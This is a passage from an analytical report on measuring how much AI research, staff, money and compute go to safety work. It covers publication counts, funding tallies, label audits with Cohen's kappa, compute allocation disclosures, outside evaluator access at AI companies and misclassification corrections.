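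The American figures are a stronger reason not to join the releases. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, counted about 30,000 safety articles and attributed 40 percent of them, or about 12,000, to American authors. Their share was 30 percent (about 13,500 articles) in the next release and is 21 percent (11,829 articles) in the latest.

A change in ETO's data probably explains why its total for American safety articles fell between the second and third releases. The third release drops 2018 and adds 2024, so if nothing else had changed, American authors would have published almost 1,700 fewer articles in 2024 than in 2018. But the latest page shows American output growing by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. ETO says the update uses more accurate records of authors' employers and a new classification of research fields. Someone studying a trend should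 therefore compare years within one release.

### A tracker of conference papers

A tracker posted in 2026 uses a much smaller corpus, the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety (work on the most advanced models and on misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety therefore falls outside the tracker's safety class.

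The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2 percent.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers labelled safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

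The growth is too large for a few papers to explain, but the usual figure, a 25-fold rise in share, depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model missed three papers that year, the true rise would be about 19-fold. The increase from 101 papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025 is better evidence of growth.

The tracker's makers also had the model sort the safety papers into 17 subfields. The largest were interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). Reviewers have the most trouble classifying work on interpretability and on preference learning, a common form of alignment training. Interpretability and alignment training together make up 48 percent of the safety papers.

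Without them, the total falls to 1,214. Those papers were still accepted at the conferences, so the denominator stays the same:

(2,328 − 657 − 457) / 55,794 = 2.2 percent

Dropping only interpretability gives 3.0 percent, and dropping only alignment training gives 3.4 percent. The 2.2 percent figure is not necessarily the correct share, because many of the 1,114 papers probably do address a stated harm. But the total depends heavily on whether to count interpretability and alignment training, and a reader might reasonably decide either one differently.

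The corpus also leaves out a lot of safety research published in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The tracker lists only nine papers on control in eight years, although control is one of the two subjects that AISI's Alignment Project was set up to fund. The tracker's makers therefore describe their data as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole field.

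### Three more counts of papers

*Whose Safety?* labels 2,182 of 69,290 papers as safety, or 3.1 percent, across ten conferences that include the tracker's three. Safety's share was 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025, close to the tracker's yearly figures.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both projects used DeepSeek models, nearly identical sets of four classes and many of the same papers, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. *Whose Safety?*, however, adds a second step, in which the model judges how central safety is to each paper and discards those that mention it only in passing. Requiring safety to be a main goal removed almost a third of the 3,172 papers kept by the first step. Excluding interpretability and alignment training would also reduce the share from 3.1 to 1.5 percent.

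For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. They then used one of Google's language models to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

Roytburg and Miller used the search terms again to divide the remaining papers. A paper that matched only safety terms was "pure" safety, and one that also matched terms from the ethics list was "mixed". An article on "red teaming" that also mentioned "transparency", an ethics term, would be mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers and 609 mixed ones. Safety's share is 2.8 percent if only the pure papers count, or 3.4 percent with the mixed papers.

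That is very close to the 3.1 percent in *Whose Safety?*, but the two studies mostly counted different papers. *Whose Safety?* found 1,882 of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety in its own corpus. It had classed only 27 percent of them as safety, 31 percent as reliability and explainability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics. *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness and all explainability as safety, and some of its other safety papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, such as work on "conservative" reinforcement learning.

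Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found the highest share of safety papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They labelled 1,178 of them, or 12.5 percent, as "safety and reliability". The label covers harms before and after a product's release, including bias, privacy and misinformation.

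Their results also make it easy to divide by the wrong number. They list 383 safety papers from companies beside 2,157 papers for "all generative AI", which suggests a safety share of 18 percent. But their overall total of 9,439 is correct only if the 2,157 excludes the safety papers. The denominator should therefore be the sum of the two figures, 2,540, which makes the companies' safety share 15 percent.

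For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. This stops a university from getting full credit for a paper with one local author and 30 from elsewhere. It also raises safety's overall share from 12.5 to 13.6 percent.

Counting citations is riskier because a few papers have so many. Strauss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, with about 13,000 citations, seemed to be missing from their data. OpenAI's generative AI papers in the study had 17,709 citations in total, so including InstructGPT would have raised that number by about 73 percent.

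### Why the shares do not form a series

| Count | What it treats as safety | Corpus | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier release | Broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, latest release | The same | The same, with revised data | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | Roughly 3% (calculated) |
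| Conference tracker | Advanced models and misalignment | Three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Advanced models, misuse and catastrophic risk | Ten conferences, main programme only | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *Mind the Gap!* | Broad, with robustness and explainability but not bias | Twelve conferences, with some workshops | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
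| Strauss and colleagues | Broad, with bias, privacy and harms after release | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

In the tracker's data, safety's share was 0.9 percent for 2019 to 2023 and 8.3 percent for 2026, about a ninefold rise. Comparing the 2026 figure with ETO's 2 percent for 2018 to 2023 would make the rise look only fourfold. ETO's share is more than twice the tracker's for almost the same period, probably in part because the tracker uses a narrower definition. Both comparisons also set a figure covering several years against one for a single year.

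The denominators differ even more than the definitions. ETO has one of the broadest definitions in the table and the lowest share, partly because it divides by all kinds of AI research, including those 200,000 articles on medicine. Strauss and colleagues divide by papers on generative AI from institutions they chose for their contributions to AI research. Neither denominator is wrong, but the resulting shares aren't interchangeable.

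Some totals have no useful denominator. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, 14 percent of those they found, but their search was for safety papers, so the percentage doesn't measure safety's share of AI research.

The best way to measure a trend is to compare years within a single study. A range with the definitions attached describes the current level more accurately than an average of the six shares.

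### Counting people

The most detailed recent headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy. It counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Three years earlier, the same author had estimated 300 for technical work and 100 for related work.

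The author looked for organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, then used their websites to estimate how many staff each had. This is the organisational-home test, which usually counts some people it shouldn't and misses others it should count. The technical list includes 29 people at Goodfire, which also works on genetics and new materials. The other list originally included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where a member of staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

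The list also mistakenly includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Removing one entry would lower the technical total of 620, which the author rounds to 600, by 10 or 40.

A university researcher objected that the figure measures the number of people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do safety research without calling it that. The author agreed. The conference tracker supports the objection. Its makers searched the text of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2026 they found such a link in 150 of 954 papers, or 16 percent. They think they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which would not change the result much. The headcount probably leaves out most people who wrote the papers that the tracker labels as safety.

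600 is a reasonable estimate of the staff of organisations known for technical safety work in 2025, but probably a large underestimate of everyone doing such work. Dividing a paper count by 600 would not give a meaningful number of papers per researcher, because people outside those organisations wrote most of the papers.

### Counting philanthropic money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, is the best current list of philanthropic funders. It relies on public information and best guesses. For funders that support several causes, it is meant to include only their AI safety grants.

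| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
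| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | About $33 million |

The amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less certain because it combines grants already made with plans. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview in 2026, $150 million more than the current version.

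Coefficient Giving supplies 72 percent of the 2025 sum, so how Manifund calculated Coefficient Giving's amount affects the total more than all the other rows combined. Manifund added the public grants of two funds, $324.3 million from one devoted to transformative AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks. Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, but the public database is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, which is more than the first fund's total public grants. A $160 million grant announced in July 2026 is also missing from the database.

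Sorting the grants by cause changes the total too. Manifund's figure of $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to cover everything the fund gave in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined the websites of the 89 organisations recommended for grants and assigned each to one or two causes. It put AI's share at about 86 percent, which would take roughly $5 million off Manifund's figure. Sorting by cause could matter more for the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" programme includes biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Many definitions of AI safety research would leave out much of that.

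These sums include training courses, policy work and advocacy as well as research, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Some funders give money to other funders, which pass it on to the people who do the work. Suppose Fund A gives away $10 million in a year, with $6 million going to research groups and $4 million to Fund B, which passes it all on to other research groups. Adding up the two funds' grants gives $14 million, but the research groups received only $10 million.

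Manifund warns that its list counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking scheme. Anyone who adds that $2 million to the scheme's expected $45 million will count it twice.

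Manifund thinks this double counting doesn't change the overall picture, and for 2025 that is probably right. It identifies $1.75 million in grants that passed through its own platform from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, about 0.3 percent of the total. The risk is greater for 2026, when several intermediaries expect to handle tens of millions of dollars each. Longview's figures could cause double counting in any year, because it mostly advises wealthy donors, and the money it says it moved could also appear in their own accounts.

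The simplest correction is to subtract every grant from one listed funder to another:

money reaching projects = all grants − grants between listed funders

In the example, that is $14 million minus $4 million, or $10 million. The formula works for a single year only if Fund B spends the money in the year it arrives. If Fund B keeps $1 million until January, the research groups receive $9 million that year, and the other $1 million belongs in the next year's total.

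Another method is to ignore the funders and add up what the research groups report receiving. That would avoid the problem as long as the groups didn't pass money to one another, but someone would have to collect accounts from hundreds of organisations. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, which tracks donations connected with the effective altruism movement, describes an attempt to explore this method. Getting data from nearly all the relevant charities proved much harder than expected, and the people consulted showed little interest in the project.

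## Auditing the labels

Readers can't tell how far to trust a field total unless they know how many of the labels behind it are wrong. ETO published the precision and sensitivity of its classifier, so readers can roughly judge the error in its count. An audit can estimate the same two measures for labels that people applied by hand.

Suppose a research agency keeps a database of 10,000 AI projects. Its staff have labelled 608 of them (6.1 percent) as safety research, and an outside auditor wants to know how accurate that share is.

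### Preparing the samples

The auditor writes down the rule for what counts as safety research before seeing any of the agency's labels. Otherwise it would be easy to adjust the definition until the labels looked good or bad. The rule should also cover hard cases, such as dual-benefit work. Testing it on about 20 projects outside the audit usually exposes some gaps. If the agency has a written definition, the auditor should normally use it, because an auditor with a narrower one would report differences in definition as labeling mistakes.

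The auditor then lists every project, including those nobody has connected with safety. Reviewers won't see a project missing from this list, because the sample is drawn from it. The auditor also removes duplicates and decides whether a programme with ten grants counts as one project or ten.

The auditor then draws two random samples, one of 200 labelled projects and one of 400 from the 9,392 unlabelled ones. A single random sample of 600 from the whole database would contain only about 36 labelled projects, too few to estimate the false positive rate well. Reading only labelled projects would miss every false negative.

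### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

The auditor shuffles the two samples together and removes the names of teams and funding programmes, because a grant from an "AI safety fund" would reveal the label. Two reviewers then read all 600 projects separately, without knowing which ones the agency labelled. Some clues will remain, because applicants who wanted the label may have filled their summaries with safety terms. The reviewers should therefore also see the methods and any results.

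Their decisions on the 200 labelled projects might look like this:

| | Reviewer B: safety | Reviewer B: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safety | 95 | 15 |
| Reviewer A: not safety | 15 | 75 |

They agree on 170 projects, or 85 percent, but they would have agreed on some of them by luck. Each reviewer called 110 of the 200 projects safety research, which is 55 percent. Two people who said "safety" at random 55 percent of the time would both say it for 30.25 percent of projects and both say "not safety" for 20.25 percent, so they would agree 50.5 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is a standard measure that allows for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

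κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.70

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. ETO's staff and other CSET researchers agreed 75 percent of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.5 if both groups had called half the articles safety research.

Kappa can be low when safety research is rare, even if the reviewers almost always agree. Suppose that among the 400 unlabelled projects, both reviewers say "safety" for two and "not safety" for 394, and they split on the other four, two each way. They agree 99 percent of the time, yet kappa is only 0.49, because two people who each said "safety" for a random 1 percent of projects would agree 98 percent of the time. If the auditor pools all 600 projects, kappa is 0.82, higher than in either sample, because it now also reflects the reviewers' agreement that one sample has many safety projects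 and the other hardly any. Publishing the counts for each sample is better than publishing a single kappa for the whole audit.

A third reader, who also hasn't seen the agency's labels, settles the disputes and writes down the reasons. If several disputes come from the same gap in the rule, the auditor should fix the rule and have the reviewers reread every project it affects, including those they agreed on. In this example, the third reader counts ten of the 30 disputed labelled projects and one of the four disputed unlabelled projects as safety research. The agency was therefore right about 105 of the 200 labelled projects and missed three safety projects among the 400 unlabelled ones.

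### From the samples to a total

The auditor scales each result up to the group it came from:

correctly labelled = 608 × 105/200 ≈ 319

missed = 9,392 × 3/400 ≈ 70

That makes about 389 safety projects, or 3.9 percent of the database, compared with the agency's 6.1 percent. The agency's labels have a precision of 52.5 percent and a sensitivity of about 82 percent (319 out of 389).

Another pair of random samples would have given somewhat different numbers. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals would include the true value. The interval runs from about 277 to 361 for the correctly labelled projects and from about 15 to 205 for the missed ones. The second interval is more than twice as wide, even though the reviewers read twice as many unlabelled projects as labelled ones.

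The number of missed projects is more uncertain because each unlabelled project in the sample stands for about 23 in the database, while each labelled one stands for about three. One more false negative would therefore raise the estimated total much more than one more false positive would lower it. The estimate also rests on only three missed projects. If the agency had missed 205, the reviewers would have expected to find about nine in the sample, but they would still have found three or fewer about one time in 40.

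If the 319 is right, the total could be from 334 to 524, or 3.3 to 5.2 percent of the database. The auditor can be confident that the agency's 6.1 percent is too high, but can't tell whether its staff miss hardly any safety research or more than a third of it.

A dispute about an unlabelled project can also affect the total more than one about a labelled project. The estimate of missed projects would have been 141 if the third reader had accepted all four disputed unlabelled projects, and 47 if the reader had rejected them all. Those four decisions could move the total by 94 projects, slightly more than all 30 disputes about labelled projects combined.

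If the auditor read 1,600 unlabelled projects instead of 400 and found misses at the same rate, the interval would narrow only to between 36 and 123. A more efficient way to improve the estimate is to keep the sample at 400 but draw more of it from projects where misses are likely. Suppose 892 of the unlabelled projects use words such as "robustness" or "alignment", and these include 60 of the 70 that the agency missed. If the auditor took half the sample from this group and half from the other 8,500, the typical sampling error would fall from about 41 projects to about 26.

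The auditor still has to check some of the 8,500 projects. If reviewers find no cases in a random sample of n, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. If they find none in 200, for example, the rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, or about 128 missed projects.

Finally, the auditor publishes the rule, the source of the list, the counts from both samples and the error rates with their intervals. Anyone with another total that the same staff produced using the same procedure can then use the error rates to correct it.

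### What happened with climate-aid labels

Aid donors have labelled their own projects for much longer than AI funders have. Members of a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, use *Rio markers* to record which aid projects have environmental aims. The OECD added a marker for adaptation to climate change in 2009 and has since changed the definition a few times, but the system still works in much the same way (OECD 2025). Devex explains that a project can qualify if climate is its "principal" purpose or just a "significant" factor. The markers are a version of the stated-purpose test, because the project's documents must state the aim explicitly.

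In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues reviewed all 5,200 projects that donors had reported as adaptation for 2012 and concluded that the lack of independent quality control made the data "almost entirely unreliable". Researchers at Brown University and the College of William and Mary judged that as many as 70 percent of the projects that major donors marked as climate-related between 2000 and 2006 had no climate benefit. If so, the precision of those labels may have been as low as 30 percent, far worse than in the invented database.

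Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) tried to find out why donors made these mistakes. They used keyword searches and hand-coding to assess the climate content of every project in an aid database, then compared the results with the donors' labels and with political conditions in each country. Some donors had misunderstood the marker and some had been careless, but politics also had a systematic effect. Donors were more likely to over-report where the public cared about the environment but knew less about climate issues.

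Careless labelling produces both false positives and false negatives, but people who benefit from a high total make more false positives, so an auditor shouldn't expect the errors to cancel out. An AI company that wants to look responsible has a similar reason to apply the safety label generously, so someone else should check its labels.

These studies also show why the choice of sample matters. Weikmans and colleagues started from projects that already had the adaptation label, so their audit could find over-reporting but not adaptation work that donors had failed to mark. Michaelowa and Michaelowa assessed unmarked projects too. Previous audits had relied on small samples from short periods, so Borst, Wencker and Niekler later used machine learning to estimate over-reporting across all the aid activities donors had reported since the markers began. But the classifier makes its own mistakes,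 which researchers need to measure, as ETO did.

Funders can also apply a label to more projects without increasing their total spending. In *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid*, Wood and Leng found that the share of Australian aid projects claimed as adaptation had risen rapidly since 2019. Although Australia's total aid had not risen since 2018, its reported climate aid had.

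Outsiders could do all this because donors publish a description of each project. Even so, a study covered by Devex recommended that donors link to the documents for projects above a certain value. It also recommended a common benchmark for assessing reports. AI companies publish nothing comparable about the jobs they run on their chips.

### A proposal for auditing compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to create and audit such a record. A company would log and classify its jobs, publish how it divided its compute, and have an outside auditor check the result. Dean and Larsen call this a "verified compute allocation disclosure" and suggest publishing a new one every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

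Under Dean and Larsen's rule, any job with a capability benefit counts as capabilities work. Reviewers don't have to weigh that benefit against a safety benefit, which should make it easier for them to agree. They still have to decide whether a small or indirect benefit is enough, and Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to draw and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute outside the capabilities category. Having two reviewers label the same jobs and calculating a kappa for their agreement would show how much trouble the edge cases cause in practice.

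Each disclosure would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. The company would draw them at random in proportion to the compute they used, so a project with 10 percent of the non-capabilities compute would have a 10 percent chance of selection at each draw. Because of this weighting, the fraction of misclassified projects in the sample is an estimate of the fraction of misclassified compute.

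Because the sample is only thirty descriptions, up to about a tenth of the non-capabilities compute could still be capabilities work even if readers found nothing wrong with any of them (by the rule of three, 3/30). That isn't a serious problem for Dean and Larsen's purpose, because research with minimal capability effects uses 4 percent of the company's compute in their example, and a tenth of that is 0.4 percent of the total.

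The sample includes only work that the company has classed as non-capabilities, which is a more important limit for anyone who wants to know how much the company spends on safety. It can reveal capabilities research that was misclassified, but it misses any safety research classed as capabilities. That omission makes sense for Dean and Larsen, who want to slow AI progress. A measure of safety effort would also need a sample of the jobs classed as capabilities, for the same reason that the agency's auditor had to read unlabelled projects.

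Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have good reason to misreport. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even then. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute.) They say in their introduction to the proposal that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail, so the 6 percent is a rough forecast.

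Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the size of the category. If it means 6 percent of all compute, it would hardly matter for judging whether capabilities research used most of a company's chips, since its share in the example is 64 percent. But the error is larger than the example's entire 4 percent for non-capabilities research. It would also be a problem under the 15 percent cap that Dean and Larsen use to estimate the effects of a slowdown, because a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21.

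Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors have to verify both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. The agency's auditor had the same problem with projects missing from the database. A university department might leave a project off a list by accident, but a company under a cap could gain a great deal by hiding compute. Lifland would ideally like governments to support the auditors.

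### Access to a company's records

To check jobs against code and data, an auditor has to see material that AI companies guard closely. In September 2026, Amodei compared Anthropic's planned outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

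Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026). The evaluators can therefore publish a conclusion, but Anthropic can make them remove much of the evidence for it.

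METR published its November assessment in roughly that form. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not safety labels, but it is a good test of what evaluators with unusual access can tell the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

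METR's evaluators saw some of the records needed to audit compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material, which included the training compute used in each domain. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

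Anthropic said it had redacted most of METR's key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that says it wants AI progress to slow down. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. The benchmark analysis that METR could publish gave a rate between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR did the calculation.

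METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they concealed. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report.

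A smaller METR review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access that METR's team later received. Evaluators who see more confidential information should expect more redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

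### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is far from enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has given METR.

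The objection about staff is weaker for an audit of labels than for an assessment of everything a company does. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on each of 600 projects, they would need 300 hours in total, or about seven and a half weeks of one person's time, compared with about 27 weeks for METR's assessment. Social ties are also less of a problem if reviewers can't see which team ran a project or how the company labelled it, and if they publish their counts. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement or decide which records evaluators see, unless evaluators had a legal right of access.

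Gyges wrote in September, before METR published an assessment unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown. The assessment is some evidence that METR will report unwelcome findings, but it can't show what METR would do if its access were at risk.

OpenAI's arrangement may give evaluators less access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors fall short of this.

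### Giving auditors something to check

Access is of limited use to auditors if a company hasn't made claims precise enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around safety claims that developers state and evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, takes part of its approach from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

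It is easier to make a checkable claim about the share of research devoted to safety than about whether a model is safe. A company could state what percentage of its research compute went to safety research in a given month, classifying jobs under a written rule and putting shared training runs in a separate category. An evaluator could then sample jobs from every category, have two people classify them, and report how often the company's labels were wrong.

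Much of the result could be published without helping a competitor. Anthropic cites compute information as an example of what it can't fully share, but it has already published safety's share as a percentage. A table of agreements and errors wouldn't reveal training methods either. Descriptions of individual projects are more sensitive. If a company redacted 12 of the 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's sample, the auditor could publish the other 18, report how many of the 12 were mislabeled, and let readers decide how much to take on trust.

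## How labelling errors distort shares, trends and pledges

An auditor who has estimated how often labels are wrong can use simple arithmetic to work out how far the errors have moved a published share. The calculation uses sensitivity and *specificity*, the fraction of non-safety projects that staff correctly leave unlabelled.

Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 projects in the research agency's database really are safety research, and that its staff have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. They label 320 of the 400 safety projects. They also label 3 percent of the other 9,600, which is 288. The total is 608 labels, so safety's share looks like 6.1 percent when it is really 4 percent, and only about 53 percent of the labels are right. As a formula,

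apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

= 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0608

The database has 24 times as many other projects as safety projects, so there are almost as many false positives as correct safety labels. If the true share of safety projects were 40 percent, the same staff would understate it, reporting about 34 percent. False positives and missed safety projects cancel out when the true share is about 13 percent, so the total can be right even though a fifth of the projects labelled as safety are not.

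### Working back to the true share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which rearranges the formula above:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the agency, that is (0.0608 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308 / 0.77, which recovers the 4 percent.

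In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. A separate study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent, so the corrected figure was 2.4 percent. But that specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. The standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been close to zero or nearly 10 percent.

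Specificity matters just as much for safety labels. If the agency's staff had a specificity of 96 percent instead of 97, the corrected share would be 2.7 percent, and at 98 percent it would be 5.2 percent. A ten-point change in sensitivity would move the share only to 3.5 or 4.6 percent. To correct a small share, an auditor should therefore have reviewers check mostly projects that aren't safety research. Even if they checked 400 of these, uncertainty about specificity alone would give the corrected share a standard error of about 1.1 points.

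The correction fails if staff are as likely to label other projects as safety research as they are to label real safety projects that way. If they label 30 percent of each, the apparent share is 30 percent whatever the true share is, and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give a true share below zero, as it does for an apparent share of 2 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. At that specificity, false positives should produce an apparent share of 3 percent even if there are no safety projects. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result can mean the error rates came from a population unlike the one in the study.

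Error rates from one database may not apply to another, even if the same people did the labelling, because some collections contain more borderline projects. Precision, the share of safety labels that are correct, is even less likely to carry over because it also depends on how much of the database is safety research. If the agency's staff worked with the same sensitivity and specificity on a database in which 20 percent of projects were safety research, about 87 percent of their safety labels would be correct, up from 53 percent. A precision figure from a specialist collection is therefore not a reliable estimate for AI research as a whole.

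### A rise that never happened

Labelling errors can also create a trend. Suppose the true share stays at 4 percent and sensitivity stays at 80 percent, but specificity falls from 99 to 97 percent over five years. The apparent share rises from 4.2 to 6.1 percent. Someone reading the agency's reports would conclude that safety's share of AI research had grown by almost half, although only false positives had increased, from 96 to 288.

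This could easily happen if safety becomes a fashionable label, because new AI safety programmes lead more researchers to mention safety in their summaries. Most of them would be honest, since a more accurate medical model, for example, may well harm fewer patients. But if the agency's staff classify projects by these summaries, two more mislabelled projects in every hundred are enough to produce the false rise.

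Correcting both years with the old specificity makes the error worse. It gives the correct 4 percent for the first year but 6.4 percent for the second. The only safe method is to audit a sample from each year under the same written definition, then correct each year with its own error rates.

Researchers may also stop using a label. If they begin to write "security" where they used to write "safety", sensitivity falls and the total misses more real safety research. At the agency, a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 50 percent would lower the apparent share from 6.1 to 4.9 percent.

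Labelling errors are less likely to explain a large rise. The tracker of machine-learning conferences found that safety's share of papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. For false positives to explain all of that, the classifier would have to have mislabelled almost no non-safety papers in 2019 but about one in 12 in 2026. Changes in wording might account for part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

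### One large job

A single labelling mistake matters more when the total is money or compute than when it is a number of projects, because projects differ so much in size. Suppose a company runs 200 research projects that use 100 units of compute in total. It labels 30 of them as safety, and those use 6 units. Two of the 30 are dual-benefit projects that together use 3 units. One of the projects not labelled as safety is a preference-training run that uses 10 units.

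| Rule | Safety projects | Share of projects | Safety compute | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own labels | 30 | 15% | 6 | 6% |
| Count the preference training as well | 31 | 15.5% | 16 | 16% |
| Leave out the dual-benefit projects | 28 | 14% | 3 | 3% |

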